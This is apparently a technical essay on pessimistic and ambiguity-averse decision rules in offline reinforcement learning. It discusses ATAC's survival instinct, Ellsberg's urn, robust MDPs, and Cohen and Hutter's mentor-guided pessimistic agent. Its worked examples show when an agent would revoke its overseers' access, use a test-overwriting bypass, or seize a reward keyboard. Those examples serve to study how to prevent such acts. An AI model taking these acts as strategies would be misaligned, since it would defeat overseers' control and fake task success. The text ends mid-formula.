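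A method can be robust to a wrong reward without being pessimistic. The decision transformer scored between 62.4 and 63.5 on the medium-quality hopper data under all four rewards, and imitation does not use the reward. ATAC's results stand out because it was insensitive to the reward and also did much better than the behavior in the data.

### Why the agent ignored the reward

The cause is easier to see in a small grid world, where an agent has 20 steps to reach a key while avoiding lava. It gets 1 for the key, −1 for touching lava and −0.01 for other moves. The data contain 100 copies of an ideal route and 400 of a route whose recording stops when the agent touches lava. Imitation follows the more common route and scores −1.19. Pessimistic value iteration reaches the key and scores 0.92, the highest possible score, whether it uses the true reward or any of the three wrong ones.

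Only the successful recordings last all 20 steps. The lava recordings stop early, so the data do not show what happens next, and the algorithm assigns the lowest possible value to whatever follows. It therefore gives a route through the lava a very low value, however high the recorded reward.

Whether a pessimistic algorithm has reason to stay within the data depends on how low it scores unrecorded actions. The original algorithm scores them at zero, so staying within the data has no advantage if every recorded reward is also zero. Li and colleagues instead set the minimum below any total that the altered rewards could produce.

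Their general proof treats pessimism as a hidden constraint. Roughly, a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm must do well under every reward function that agrees with the records on recorded actions, whatever it pays elsewhere down to some minimum of −R. One of these functions charges R for each step outside the data. In a simplified version of the argument, let C be the expected number of such steps per episode. Let E be the most the agent can lose under this function compared with a policy that never leaves the data, and let G be the largest possible difference between two policies' rewards inside the data. Then

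R × C ≤ E + G

In a 20-step task with rewards between 0 and 1, G is at most 20. If R is 2,000 and E is negligible, C is at most 0.01, or one step outside the data per hundred episodes. The inequality does not include the true reward for a bypass outside the data, so raising that reward cannot make the agent more likely to take the bypass.

Li and colleagues call this incentive to remain within the data a "survival instinct". Unlike imitation, it also discourages actions that are common in the data but can later lead to states the data don't cover. They prove this property for ATAC, PSPI and several other methods, but not for CQL. Their result for MOPO assumes that its penalty for uncertain predictions is large everywhere outside the data. That assumption would fail if MOPO's models confidently predicted the effect of an untried script.

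### What the data must be like

How well a policy can do by staying within the data depends on the behavior the data contain. The main theorem therefore requires the data to have a favorable bias, meaning that every policy that stays within the data and nearly maximizes the wrong reward must also be nearly the best by the true reward. The data must also cover the best policy.

Data can meet this condition in several ways. If the best policy produced all the records, a new policy can stay within them only by copying it, so training works with any reward. Data can also favor longer episodes. For example, if people stop a robot before it does damage, the policies that can keep running are the good ones. The data for the hopper and the lava also favored longer episodes.

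The case closest to circumvention is a proxy reward that is accurate within the data and wrong elsewhere, such as a test suite that scores every recorded fix correctly and is wrong only about an unrecorded script. If the proxy is off by at most ε per step on recorded actions, the true loss is at most 2ε/(1 − γ), plus a term that shrinks with more data and stronger pessimism. With ε = 0.001 and γ = 0.99, the first term is 0.2, out of a possible total of 100. This term does not depend on the size of the proxy's errors outside the data.

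Safety alone has a weaker requirement. If the data contain only safe states, and some safe policy can stay within them, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will rarely reach an unsafe state, whatever the reward. Li and colleagues tested this on 16 simulated driving and navigation datasets. They deleted every recorded step that had a safety cost, then trained ATAC on the rest with the ordinary reward. ATAC stayed within the cost limit on nine of the datasets, while the best specialized safety method for each dataset, which could use all the data, did so on seven. Deleting the unsafe steps helped, but on the four tasks that involved circling, ATAC's cost was still 2.8 to 6.0 times the limit.

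Broader data weaken the protection because more behaviors stay within the records, and the choice among them depends on the reward. On the hopper data from many policies, ATAC's scores fell from about 100 to between 48 and 77 under the wrong rewards. The running robot is a clearer case because its episodes always last 1,000 steps, so episode length doesn't indicate quality. On its mixture of middling and expert data, ATAC scored 91.5 with the true reward and 41.0 to 46.4 with the wrong ones, which was worse than imitation at 67.9. Researchers usually prefer diverse data because they may contain a better policy, but finding that policy requires a reward good enough to identify it.

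A few bad examples can remove the favorable bias. Li and colleagues note that the bias may be absent even when the records come from an expert, if the expert occasionally takes very poor actions. The constraint in the theorem does not distinguish common actions from rare ones. A count-based penalty on the rare action also shrinks as records accumulate.

The same insensitivity makes a pessimistic agent harder to correct. Li and colleagues warn that relabeling the rewards may not stop the agent from learning a harmful pattern in the data, such as a social bias. Designers may have to change the data themselves.

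## Ambiguity aversion and choosing by the worst plausible probability

The methods described so far penalize each action according to the data about it. In the best-known model from economists who study ambiguity, a person instead considers a set of probability distributions and judges each option by whichever distribution is worst for it. The set can represent doubts about things an agent has never counted, such as what other people will do. Using such a set can also lead a pessimistic agent to remove its overseers.

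### Ellsberg's urn

An urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other sixty are black or yellow in unknown proportion. Someone draws one ball, and each of four bets pays $100 if it wins.

| Winning color | Chance of winning |
|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 |
| Black | between 0 and 2/3 |
| Red or yellow | between 1/3 and 1 |
| Black or yellow | 2/3 |

Most people would rather bet on red than on black, and on black or yellow than on red or yellow. No single set of probabilities fits both choices. The first implies that red is more likely than black. The second implies

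p(black) + p(yellow) > p(red) + p(yellow)

and therefore that black is more likely than red. Risk aversion can't explain the choices either, because every bet has the same two possible payoffs.

Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, argued that such behavior is deliberate and orderly even though it does not maximize expected utility (a number for how good an outcome is, much like reward) under any probabilities. On this account, many people act as if bad outcomes were somewhat more likely than their best estimates, though they don't expect the worst.

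The choices break the sure-thing principle. Under this principle, a result that two options share in some event should not affect the choice between them. The bets on red and on black both lose if the ball is yellow. The other two bets differ only in that both win on yellow, yet most people's preference reverses. Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2002), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making Under Ambiguity*, accept that the case for breaking the principle is debatable, but think many people would stand by these choices after reflection.

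### The maxmin rule and the axiom it weakens

Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, suggest that people know too little about such an urn to settle on one distribution, so they consider a set C of them. The value of an option f is its expected utility under the worst member of the set:

V(f) = min over P in C of E_P[u(f)]

The person then picks the option with the highest value. Let winning have utility 1 and losing 0, and let C include every possible mixture of balls. The bet on red is worth 0.333 and the bet on black 0. The bet on red or yellow is worth 0.333 and the bet on black or yellow 0.667. These values produce the usual choices. So does a much narrower set, in which the probability of black lies between 1/4 and 5/12. The bet on black is then worth 0.25, and the bet on red or yellow 0.583.

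A lower confidence bound is a special case of the maxmin rule. If C contains every success probability within 0.5/√n of the observed frequency, the maxmin value equals the score from the first worked example.

Expected utility theory depends on an axiom called independence. It requires that if you prefer option f to option g, you also prefer a coin toss between f and any third option h to a coin toss between g and h. Gilboa and Schmeidler's weaker axiom, certainty-independence, requires this only when h is equally good whichever ball comes out.

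The urn shows why they weakened the independence axiom. With the full set of mixtures, maxmin ranks the bet on red above the bet on black. Suppose a coin toss now decides whether each bet is kept or replaced by a bet on yellow. The toss between black and yellow wins with probability 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3, whatever is in the urn. The toss between red and yellow wins with probability only 1/6 if there are no yellow balls. The ranking reverses because black and yellow hedge each other. Mixing both original bets with the same sure prize leaves their order unchanged, because a sure prize can't hedge either bet.

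Another axiom, uncertainty aversion, requires that a mixture of two equally good options be at least as good as either. Gilboa and Schmeidler prove that these two axioms and some standard ones hold exactly when a person follows the maxmin rule for some utility function and some closed, convex set C. The person's preferences also determine C uniquely, unless the person is indifferent between all options. The designer of an artificial agent, however, has to supply the set, and the agent's choices depend heavily on what it contains.

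### Two less extreme rules

Klibanoff and colleagues object that C mixes up beliefs and attitudes. A larger set may mean that a person knows less or that they are more cautious, and the maxmin rule does not separate the two. Their smooth model does:

V(f) = E_μ[φ(E_π[u(f)])]

π is one candidate distribution, and μ is the person's belief about which candidate is right. The inner average is the option's expected utility if π is right. The function φ transforms that number, and the outer average combines the results for all the candidates. If φ is a straight line, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. If φ is concave, meaning it flattens as utility rises, the person dislikes options whose expected utility varies between candidates.

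For example, suppose the sixty unknown balls are either all black or all yellow, with equal odds, and φ is the square root. The bet on black then wins with probability 2/3 or 0, and in the model it is equivalent to a bet with a known probability of 0.167. This is lower than the 0.333 for red but higher than maxmin's zero. The bet on red or yellow is equivalent to 0.622, compared with 0.667 for black or yellow, so the model reproduces Ellsberg's choices. Maxmin is the limiting case of infinite ambiguity aversion.

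The model's original derivation relies on preferences between bets about which candidate distribution is right. Denti and Pomatto (2022) instead derive the model from preferences between ordinary options, and show that those preferences determine its parameters.

The economists Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent start from a single best guess, q, which the decision-maker does not fully trust. As Strzalecki explains in *Axiomatic Foundations of Multiplier Preferences* (2011), their rule values an option at

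V(f) = min over p of {E_p[u(f)] + τ KL(p‖q)}

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p ln(p/q), which is zero when p equals q and grows as they move apart. You can picture an adversary who distorts the decision-maker's beliefs to make the option look bad, but has to pay τ for each unit of divergence. A high τ makes distortion expensive and expresses trust in q. An infinite τ gives ordinary expected utility. In the same picture, maxmin lets the adversary use any distribution in C for free and none outside it. Hansen, Sargent and colleagues (2004), in *Robust Control and Model Misspecification*, connect several such two-player games to maxmin.

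The minimum has an explicit solution:

V(f) = −τ ln E_q[exp(−u(f)/τ)]

If the adversary distorts the probabilities of the three colors directly, this formula cannot reproduce Ellsberg's choices. It ranks options by the ordinary average, under q, of a transformed utility, so the first two inequalities contradict each other again. Strzalecki proves that multiplier preferences are exactly those that satisfy the sure-thing principle within a broader family, where the penalty for the adversary's distortions can take almost any form.

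The formula does work if the adversary can distort only beliefs about the urn's contents, not the odds of each draw given those contents. With the two candidate urns above and τ = 0.5, the bet on black is worth 0.23 and the bet on red or yellow 0.56, against 0.33 and 0.67 for the bets with known odds. A designer who uses this rule must therefore decide which probabilities the agent should distrust. The adversary can make an outcome more likely only if q already gives it a nonzero probability, because otherwise the divergence would be infinite.

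### Choosing over many steps

Iyengar (2002), in *Robust dynamic programming*, extends maxmin to tasks with many steps. Standard planning methods treat estimated transition probabilities as exact, even when they come from limited data. Iyengar gives each state and action its own set P(s, a) of possible distributions over the next state, and proves that the best guaranteed value satisfies

V(s) = max over a of min over p in P(s, a) of E_p[r + γV(s′)]

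The agent can solve this by working backwards, as in pessimistic value iteration, but using the worst distribution in the set instead of subtracting a penalty. If an action earns 1 with an estimated probability of 0.90 and the set includes probabilities as low as 0.80, the agent values the action at 0.80.

In *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices* (2003), Nilim and El Ghaoui define the sets by a limit on the KL divergence from the estimate. A limit of about 0.044 allows that fall from 0.90 to 0.80. For small changes, the divergence grows with the square of the change, so a limit proportional to 1/n lowers the value by an amount roughly proportional to 1/√n, the same rate as in a lower confidence bound. The robust algorithm has the same worst-case complexity as the ordinary one. Nilim and El Ghaoui also prove, in *Robust control of Markov decision processes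 with uncertain transition matrices* (2005), that the agent can guarantee the same reward whether it commits to a policy before or after the adversary chooses the probabilities.

The recursion needs an assumption called rectangularity, which means that the adversary's choice for one state and action must not limit its choices elsewhere. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, gives an example in which one action leads to a good state with probability p and another leads there with probability 1 − p. If p is unknown but the same for both actions, an agent that tosses a coin between them reaches the good state half the time. If the adversary can choose a different p for each action, the agent may never reach it.

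Rectangularity also lets the adversary choose probabilities separately for steps that are linked. Suppose an agent submits code and then documentation to the same reviewer, who either approves code with probability 0.1 and documentation with probability 0.9, or the reverse. Either way, the agent can expect one approval in total. But the adversary can choose 0.1 for both, so the agent expects only 0.2 approvals. Iyengar acknowledges that the assumption is not always appropriate and is especially troublesome in tasks without a fixed end, though its effects are not serious if the agent must follow the same rule at every step.

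### When compliance is the ambiguous option

All of these rules lower the value of whichever option is ambiguous. In the earlier examples the ambiguous option was the bypass, but an agent may find its overseers harder to predict than the effects of getting rid of them.

Suppose an agent that complies with its restrictions receives a reward of 0.9 if its overseers approve its work and 0.3 if they reject it or stop the agent early. The agent does not know how likely either response is. It could instead remove the overseers' influence, perhaps by revoking their access to the system, and receive a guaranteed 0.55. For each rule, the table gives the guaranteed reward that would be as good as complying. The smooth and multiplier rules start from even odds.

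| Rule | Value of complying | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Expected reward at even odds | 0.600 | Comply |
| Smooth model, φ = square root | 0.560 | Comply |
| Multiplier preferences, τ = 1 | 0.556 | Comply |
| Multiplier preferences, τ = 0.5 | 0.515 | Remove the overseers |
| Maxmin | 0.300 | Remove the overseers |

Maxmin leads the agent to seize control where an agent without pessimism would comply. Acting as if bad outcomes were "somewhat more likely" is enough to produce this result. Under multiplier preferences, the agent removes the overseers once τ falls below about 0.88. Under maxmin with a range of odds, it removes them once the range includes a probability above 7/12, or about 58%, for the bad response.

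Rectangularity can make this worse. The agent with the two submissions would value keeping its reviewer at 0.2, so it would also give up the reviewer for a sure 0.55, even though both possible reviewers are worth 1.

The sure 0.55 is the weakest part of the example because no one has seen what happens after the overseers lose control. An agent trained only on records in which compliance is common and removal never occurs would usually find removal more uncertain than compliance. But an agent that plans with learned models, as MOPO does, may predict exactly what revoking a password does to a computer system, which is easier to predict than people's reactions.

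*The Off-Switch Game* (2016) gives a reason to expect uncertainty to have the opposite effect. In the game, a robot wants to maximize a person's utility but doesn't know how much utility an action would provide. It can act, switch itself off, or defer to the person, who either allows the action or switches the robot off. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, describes an assistant, Rob, considering a hotel that could be worth anything from −10 to 90 to Alice, with all values equally likely. Booking it without asking is worth 40 on average. Asking first is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5, because Alice will refuse if the hotel has negative value to her.

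Neth notes that this argument assumes expected-utility maximization, and that ambiguity-averse agents sometimes prefer not to learn something, even when they would give up nothing to learn it. In the simplest version of the game, however, maxmin gives Rob no reason to avoid asking. If Alice never makes a mistake, asking yields the higher of the hotel's value and zero, so it can't be worse than the alternatives.

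The result changes if oversight is unreliable, which Neth gives as a separate reason why deference is not guaranteed. If Rob mishears Alice's answer with probability e, asking is worth 40.5 − 41e. Suppose Rob knows only that e is between 0 and 2%. If he estimates it at 1%, asking is worth 40.09, so he asks. If he uses maxmin, he assumes 2%, so asking is worth only 39.68 and he books the hotel without asking.

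The main example also differs from Rob and Alice's case because its agent has a proxy reward. Rob's goal is to satisfy Alice, so Rob loses nothing when she correctly refuses. An agent with a proxy reward can lose reward even if its overseers never make a mistake, because they may correctly reject its work.

### What would keep the overseers in place

More experience with the overseers would help in this case. If complying yields 0.60 on average and the penalty after n trials is 0.5/√n, the penalized value of complying exceeds removal's certain 0.55 once n passes 100. This works only because removal yields less than complying does on average. If removal yielded 0.65, no amount of experience would be enough.

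A stronger remedy is to add worst-case hypotheses about the unprecedented act itself. If C includes a hypothesis in which a backup system catches the agent and leaves it with nothing, removal is worth 0 under maxmin and compliance is worth 0.3, so the agent complies. The new hypothesis must make removal worse than the worst case for compliance, so one in which removal yields 0.4 would not change the agent's choice.

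The designer also can't include every imaginable disaster. If C contains a world in which all actions yield zero from now on, both options score 0 and the rule no longer favors compliance. The added hypotheses have to match the records for familiar actions and predict bad outcomes only when the agent does something new. The provably pessimistic algorithms that Li and colleagues tested already treat unrecorded actions this way. A worst-case agent with a mentor can do the same by considering world-models in which unprecedented events are disastrous.

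Ordinary disagreement between models may not provide such hypotheses. *Risk ambiguity and misspecification* distinguishes ambiguity about which model in a family is right from the concern that the models themselves are wrong. If all of an agent's models predict that removal will work, only the concern that they are all wrong can lower removal's value.

Multiplier preferences do not solve this by themselves. If removal is certain to yield 0.55 under the best guess q, it is worth 0.55 for every τ. Adding a small doubt to q does not reliably help. Suppose q gives removal a 5% chance of yielding nothing. Compliance then scores higher at τ = 0.5, by 0.515 to 0.502, but removal scores higher at the more cautious τ = 0.3, by 0.480 to 0.470.

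Alternatively, the designer can make compliance the default and let the agent depart from it only for an option that is better under every distribution in C. Removal's sure 0.55 is better than 0.3 but worse than 0.9, so the agent continues to comply. If removal yielded 0.95, it would be better under every distribution, and the agent would remove the overseers.

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, propose a stricter default for shutdown instructions. They give the instruction lexical priority, so no amount of task success can compensate for evading it. In this example, the agent would compare rewards only among actions that leave the overseers in control, so it would not matter whether the reward for removal was 0.55 or 0.95.

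A priority rule works only if the agent can tell which actions violate it. Revoking the overseers' access is an obvious violation, but an agent might also weaken their influence in a way that neither it nor its designers notice. The agent would then judge that action only by its reward, unless it also penalized novelty.

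## An agent that avoids unprecedented events

In the overseer example, maxmin kept the agent compliant only after the designer added a hypothesis in which removing the overseers ends badly. Designers can't do this for every act they would regret, because they haven't thought of most of those acts. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that considers so many world-models that, for any sufficiently simple event that has not yet happened, at least one model predicts ruin afterwards. No computer could run this agent in full. But Cohen and Hutter prove that it eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor who guides it, and that a sufficiently pessimistic version will probably never cause a given new event before the mentor does.

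### From beliefs to an action

The agent starts with a possibly infinite list of world-models. Each model gives the probability of every observation and reward after any history, so its predictions can depend on everything that has happened so far, and the agent never has to see the same situation twice. Each model ν has a prior weight w(ν), and the weights add up to 1. After every step the agent updates the weights by Bayes' rule, multiplying each one by the probability its model gave to what happened and then rescaling them all to add up to 1 again.

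To choose an action, the agent ranks the models by weight and collects them from the top until their combined weight exceeds β. It works out what each policy would earn in each of these models and judges the policy by the lowest figure. Then it picks the best policy by that standard:

max over π of min over ν in the top set of V_ν(π)

V_ν(π) is the expected discounted reward of policy π in model ν, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The agent applies maxmin expected utility to a set of models that changes as it learns.

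Suppose the programming agent has three world-models left.

| World-model | Weight | Value of permitted fix | Value of bypass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward depends on the test results | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Reward depends on what reviewers think | 0.07 | 0.65 | 0.10 |
| The bypass ends all reward | 0.03 | 0.70 | 0 |

With β = 0.85, the test-results model alone is enough, so the agent uses the bypass. With β = 0.95, the agent must also include the reviewer model. The bypass is then worth 0.10 and the fix 0.65, so the agent makes the fix. With β = 0.99, the agent must include all three models, and the bypass is worth nothing.

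Experience changes these choices by eliminating models. A model in which the permitted fix ends all reward loses all its weight once the agent makes the fix and receives a reward, but the model in which the bypass ends all reward can survive as long as nobody tries the bypass.

### When the agent defers

Since pessimism discourages exploration, the agent can let its mentor choose the next action. The agent doesn't know the mentor's policy, so it keeps a second set of weights on possible mentor policies and updates them whenever the mentor acts.

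At each step the agent draws one world-model and one mentor policy at random, in proportion to their weights. It calculates what that mentor would earn in that world, and defers if this exceeds its own pessimistic value plus a random positive number Z. Suppose the sampled mentor would earn 0.90, the agent's pessimistic value is 0.70, and Z is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 2. The agent then defers with probability 10%. Z can be arbitrarily small, so even a slight advantage for the mentor sometimes makes the agent defer. Z can also exceed 1, which is more than any possible advantage, so the agent sometimes acts for itself even when the mentor looks far better.

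The agent also defers to its mentor whenever every policy has a pessimistic value of zero. The mentor would therefore decide in the case from the previous section, where maxmin gave no basis for choosing between compliance and removing the overseers because one hypothesis predicted zero reward for every action. To keep the agent from deferring forever, the designers must ensure that real rewards never fall below some small positive number, so that experience counts against models that predict zero reward for ordinary behavior.

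### What the agent learns to earn

Cohen and Hutter prove two results that hold with probability 1 for any β below 1. In the limit, the agent's own policy earns at least as much as the mentor's policy would from the same point, and the probability of deferring goes to zero.

The proof relies on the fact that a world-model can keep its weight forever only if its predictions converge to the truth about what the agent experiences. Suppose the mentor continues to do clearly better than the agent in some model that keeps its weight. The agent will then keep deferring to the mentor with a probability that doesn't shrink to zero, so it will keep seeing the results of the mentor's choices. The models in its top set come to predict those results accurately, and the pessimistic value of copying the mentor approaches its true value. Because the agent picks the policy with the highest pessimistic value,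 it can't keep doing worse than the mentor.

These results don't specify how long any of this takes. They also compare the agent with the mentor starting from the agent's current situation, so if an early mistake has ruined the prospects of both, the agent still matches the mentor.

Cohen also explained the design in a forum post with the same title as the paper (michaelcohen, 2020). The researcher Rohin Shah commented there that the agent queries its mentor "finitely many times", which is more than the paper proves. Only the deferrals forced by a pessimistic value of zero are certain to stop. The probability of deferring can go to zero while the expected number of deferrals grows without limit. If the probability at step t were 1/t, for example, the expected number would be about 7 after a thousand steps and 14 after a million.

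An agent that only matched its mentor would have little advantage over an imitator. Cohen and Hutter argue informally that a pessimistic agent should outperform its mentor, because a 99% pessimistic agent can exploit any pattern that its evidence makes more than 99% certain, and people often miss such patterns.

### Why it respects precedent

An event E is any set of histories that end in an action, such as all those in which the agent has just run a script that overwrites test results. Let μ be the true environment and w(μ) its prior weight. Cohen and Hutter's main safety theorem limits the probability that the agent will ever, at any point in its life, be the one to cause E for the first time:

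probability of failure ≤ (1 − β) / (c_E · w(μ))

Let μ_E be a twin of the true environment μ that behaves exactly like μ until E happens and gives zero reward forever after. The constant c_E is the twin's prior weight divided by w(μ). Cohen and Hutter assume that the agent's list contains every world-model that a program can run within certain limits on time and memory. A program for the twin needs only a program for μ and a check, at each step, for whether E has happened. If the program with this check stays within the limits, the twin is on the list and c_E is greater than zero.

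Until E happens, the twin and the true environment assign the same probability to everything the agent sees. Bayes' rule therefore multiplies both weights by the same factors, so the twin's weight stays at exactly c_E times the true environment's, however much evidence the agent gathers before E.

The models outside the top set have a combined weight of less than 1 − β, so the twin must be in the set if its weight is greater than 1 − β. Any policy that causes E gets no reward in the twin, and rewards are never negative, so the policy's worst-case value is zero. The agent prefers another policy if one has a positive worst-case value and otherwise defers to the mentor, so it does not cause E in either case.

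The argument fails only if the true environment loses so much weight that both it and the twin drop out of the set. This can happen if a wrong model predicts better for a while by luck. But on average, the inverse of the truth's weight neither grows nor shrinks. Suppose a coin is fair, and the agent gives a weight of 0.5 to the true model and 0.5 to a model with a 75% chance of heads. If the coin lands heads, the weight of the truth falls to 0.4 and its inverse rises from 2 to 2.5. If it lands tails, the weight rises to 0.667 and the inverse falls to 1.5, so the average inverse is still 2.

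A gambler in a fair game who can't go into debt has at most a 1/c chance of ever multiplying their money by c. This is Doob's martingale inequality, and it implies that the truth's weight has at most a 1/c chance of ever falling to w(μ)/c. The twin stays in the set as long as the truth's weight is above (1 − β)/c_E. The two thresholds are equal when c = c_E · w(μ)/(1 − β), and 1/c is then the bound in the theorem.

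### How much pessimism this takes

Let c_E = 2⁻¹⁰, or about 0.001, and w(μ) = 0.5.

| β | Bound on the probability of failure |
|---|---|
| 0.95 | 102 (no guarantee) |
| 0.999 | 2.05 (no guarantee) |
| 0.9999 | 20% |
| 0.99999 | 2% |
| 0.9999951 | 1% |

A 1% bound requires 1 − β to be about 4.9 × 10⁻⁶. For an agent that is "95% pessimistic" (β = 0.95), the bound exceeds 1, so the theorem guarantees nothing. Each bound covers only one event, so for 20 events with a 1% bound each, the combined bound is 20%.

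The chosen values are generous. A common kind of prior halves a model's weight for each additional bit in its shortest program. Under such a prior, a c_E of 2⁻¹⁰ means that the check for E adds only ten bits to the program for the true environment. If the check adds 100 bits, about a dozen characters of text, 1 − β has to be about 4 × 10⁻³³. The check can reuse parts of the environment's program, which may already represent people and computers, but it still has to pick out the relevant ones.

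A weight of 0.5 on the true model is also far more than an agent with a long list of models could start with. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act for a long time first and using the resulting weights as the new prior, which could make w(μ) quite large.

The theorem is appealing because designers don't have to define the disaster. The michaelcohen post gives the example of an event in which "everyone is probably about to be dead", and argues that designers need only an upper bound on its computational complexity. This bound ensures that the twin is on the agent's list. But to choose β, designers also need a lower bound on c_E, which depends on the prior and on how long a description of the event must be.

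### The reward keyboard

A value of β that gives no guarantee may still be enough in practice, because the twin isn't the only model that can make a bypass look bad. Cohen and Hutter imagine an agent whose operator, in Oxford, types its rewards on a keyboard. One world-model predicts that reward depends on how satisfied the operators are, and another that it depends on which keys someone presses. An agent that believes the keyboard model has a reason to seize the keyboard, and perhaps much else to keep control of it.

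Suppose the keyboard model has a weight of 0.7 and the satisfaction model 0.3. Ordinary work is worth 0.70 in both. Seizing the keyboard is worth 1 in the keyboard model and 0.05 in the satisfaction model, because it would upset the operators. An agent that maximizes expected reward values the seizure at 0.715, so it seizes the keyboard. Trying this also has information value, since the agent could learn which model is right and adjust its strategy. A pessimistic agent with β = 0.7 or more has to include the satisfaction model, so it values the seizure at no more than 0.05 and keeps working. The michaelcohen post suggests that this restraint requires a much lower β than a strong guarantee from the theorem would.

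Cohen and Hutter present this argument as motivation and don't claim to have settled the matter. Its weak point is that ordinary mistakes can refute the satisfaction model. If a pleased operator types 0.1 instead of 1, the agent receives 0.1, as the keyboard model predicts and the satisfaction model does not. After a few such errors, the satisfaction model may drop out of the top set. That leaves the keyboard model's twin, which predicts zero reward after a seizure. No typing error can refute the twin, but it may have so little weight that only an extreme β would include it in the top set.

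In a comment on the post, Shah thinks people underrate the idea that avoiding existential disaster may require only that AI systems not do "crazy high-impact things in new situations". But Shah is unsure whether pessimism, which doesn't use human values, can rule out every catastrophe and still be useful enough to replace other techniques. Shah has the same doubt about impact measures, which penalize an agent for changing the world too much. In the post, michaelcohen concedes that an agent pessimistic enough to be safe might never become much better than people. Shah adds that it might always defer. The probability of deferring goes to zero for any fixed β, but the proof doesn't guarantee that this happens within a useful time.

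### Causing E is not a useful means

Many worries about advanced agents concern actions that are valuable only for what they lead to, such as gaining access to a system to protect future reward. Cohen and Hutter call an event possibly instrumentally useful if there is any future situation in which the agent could cause it and still expect a positive value. They prove that, with at least the probability the main theorem guarantees, an unprecedented event E is not useful in this sense under the agent's pessimistic values. This is because, if the twin is in the top set, an action that causes E has a pessimistic value of zero in every situation, whatever it might help the agent do next.

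In the overseer example, the twin for removal replaces the hypothesis that the designer had to add by hand. The agent therefore complies if removal is unprecedented and its twin is in the set.

A plan that leads to E later still has some value, because the twin gives normal rewards until E happens. With γ = 0.99, a plan that earns 0.70 a step for ten steps and then causes E is worth 0.067 in the twin. If E is 500 steps away, the plan is worth 0.695, almost as much as one that never causes E. The agent might therefore prepare for a distant E, but it would have no reason to take the final action that causes it.

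### It does not act like the mentor

The main theorem implies that as β approaches 1, the agent becomes less and less likely to take any action that the mentor would never take, provided that a program can identify those actions with little computation. Cohen and Hutter also found a simple example in which the agent remains distinguishable from its mentor even as β approaches 1.

The mentor chooses between two actions, heads and tails, by flipping a fair coin. Heads gives a reward of 1 and tails gives 0.5, so the mentor's average is 0.75. For every β, the agent's long-run share of heads is above one half. This is because, in the limit, the agent has to match the mentor's 0.75 from every step onward, including steps at which it picks tails. If it alternated tails and heads from such a step, the smaller reward would come first in each pair, and with γ = 0.99 the sequence's value would be only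 0.7487, so the agent must pick heads more often than tails.

Let E be the event in which an observer, trying to tell whether a coin is fair or slightly biased, becomes 99% sure that it is biased. E would have only a small probability of happening if the mentor made every choice, but it is certain to happen eventually if the agent is in charge most of the time.

This does not contradict the precedent theorem, because the theorem allows the mentor to cause E. With β very close to 1, the agent will almost certainly not make the choice that convinces the observer. The mentor must then make it, probably because the agent's extra heads have already brought the observer close to 99%. A mentor can be almost certain to cause E when it takes over from the agent, even if it would rarely do so alone.

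### What a safe mentor has to do

The theorem can prevent a disaster only if the mentor never causes it. The mentor can meet this condition without recognizing which plans are dangerous. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) points out that in complex environments, a mentor may avoid very dangerous sequences of actions because they are complex and unfamiliar. For example, people have never accidentally performed most of the elaborate hacks that an advanced program could devise.

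The coin example shows that the mentor's record when working alone is not enough. Suppose the agent edits a build file so that the next build will overwrite the test results, and then defers. The mentor runs the build as usual, and E happens on the mentor's turn. The edit may also count as an unprecedented event if the designers consider the event "the agent takes an action that will probably lead to E". The michaelcohen post notes that the theorem applies to such events, but that they may belong to a higher complexity class than E. To recognize the edit as such an event, a program has to predict what the build file will do.

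A single precedent can also remove the protection. If the mentor once overwrites the test results while repairing the test system, and rewards continue, the twin has wrongly predicted zero reward and its weight drops to zero. A narrower event, such as overwriting the results of a failing test, may still be unprecedented, but it takes longer to describe and so has a smaller c_E.

Without a mentor, the twins would be a serious defect. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes a "dogmatic prior", under which an agent strongly believes that it will receive zero reward forever if it departs from some arbitrary policy. The agent never tests this belief, so it may never learn to act well. Cohen and Hutter's twin uses the same construction, with E as the departure. Their agent avoids getting stuck with an arbitrary policy because each thing the mentor does refutes the twin that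 predicts zero reward forever after it.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) uses a more direct test of when to defer. Its agent asks a mentor for help when the current state is far from earlier states in which it asked, and otherwise relies on what it has learned. It is meant to avoid catastrophe nearly as reliably as the mentor, with a total shortfall that approaches zero as its planned lifetime grows. Because the agent relies on a measure of distance between states, it may not ask for help in a dangerous state that looks close to a familiar one.

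### The truth must be on the list

Both the twin and the gambling argument depend on the true environment being one of the agent's world-models. Cohen and Hutter make this easy to accept by allowing very large lists of models, such as all environments that a program can approximate to any accuracy. But the weights are harder to calculate for a larger list, and a shorter list is less likely to contain an exact model of a world with people and other computers in it.

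A program must also be able to recognize the event from the agent's own history of actions, observations and rewards. For example, it can recognize that the agent ran a particular command, but it can't recognize that the command destroyed a backup the agent didn't know about unless the history contains enough information to infer this.

Even with a short list of world-models, planning is computationally infeasible. Cohen and Hutter give an algorithm that approximates the agent by evaluating every possible history up to a chosen horizon. For γ = 0.99 and an accuracy of 0.01, the horizon is 459 steps. With only two actions, one observation and two rewards, there are 4⁴⁵⁹ possible histories, or about 10²⁷⁶. The algorithm also lets the worst world-model change from step to step, as in Iyengar's robust planning, which can make it more pessimistic than the agent it approximates.

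### Golden handcuffs

Cohen returned to the problem six years later with a new agent. In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) describe the 2020 agent as more complicated than theirs, with a looser safety bound and no rate for how fast it catches up with its mentor.

The new agent maximizes ordinary expected reward. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's world-models allow rewards as low as −L, where L is large. Once it has received good rewards for a long time, it has little to gain from trying anything new and much to lose. It defers to a mentor whenever the highest value it can expect is −1 or less. It also occasionally follows a randomly chosen mentor to learn from it, and does so less often over time.

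Suppose E has just happened for the first time, and the agent gives probability p to models in which every later reward is −L. The best it can expect is then

1 − (L + 1)p

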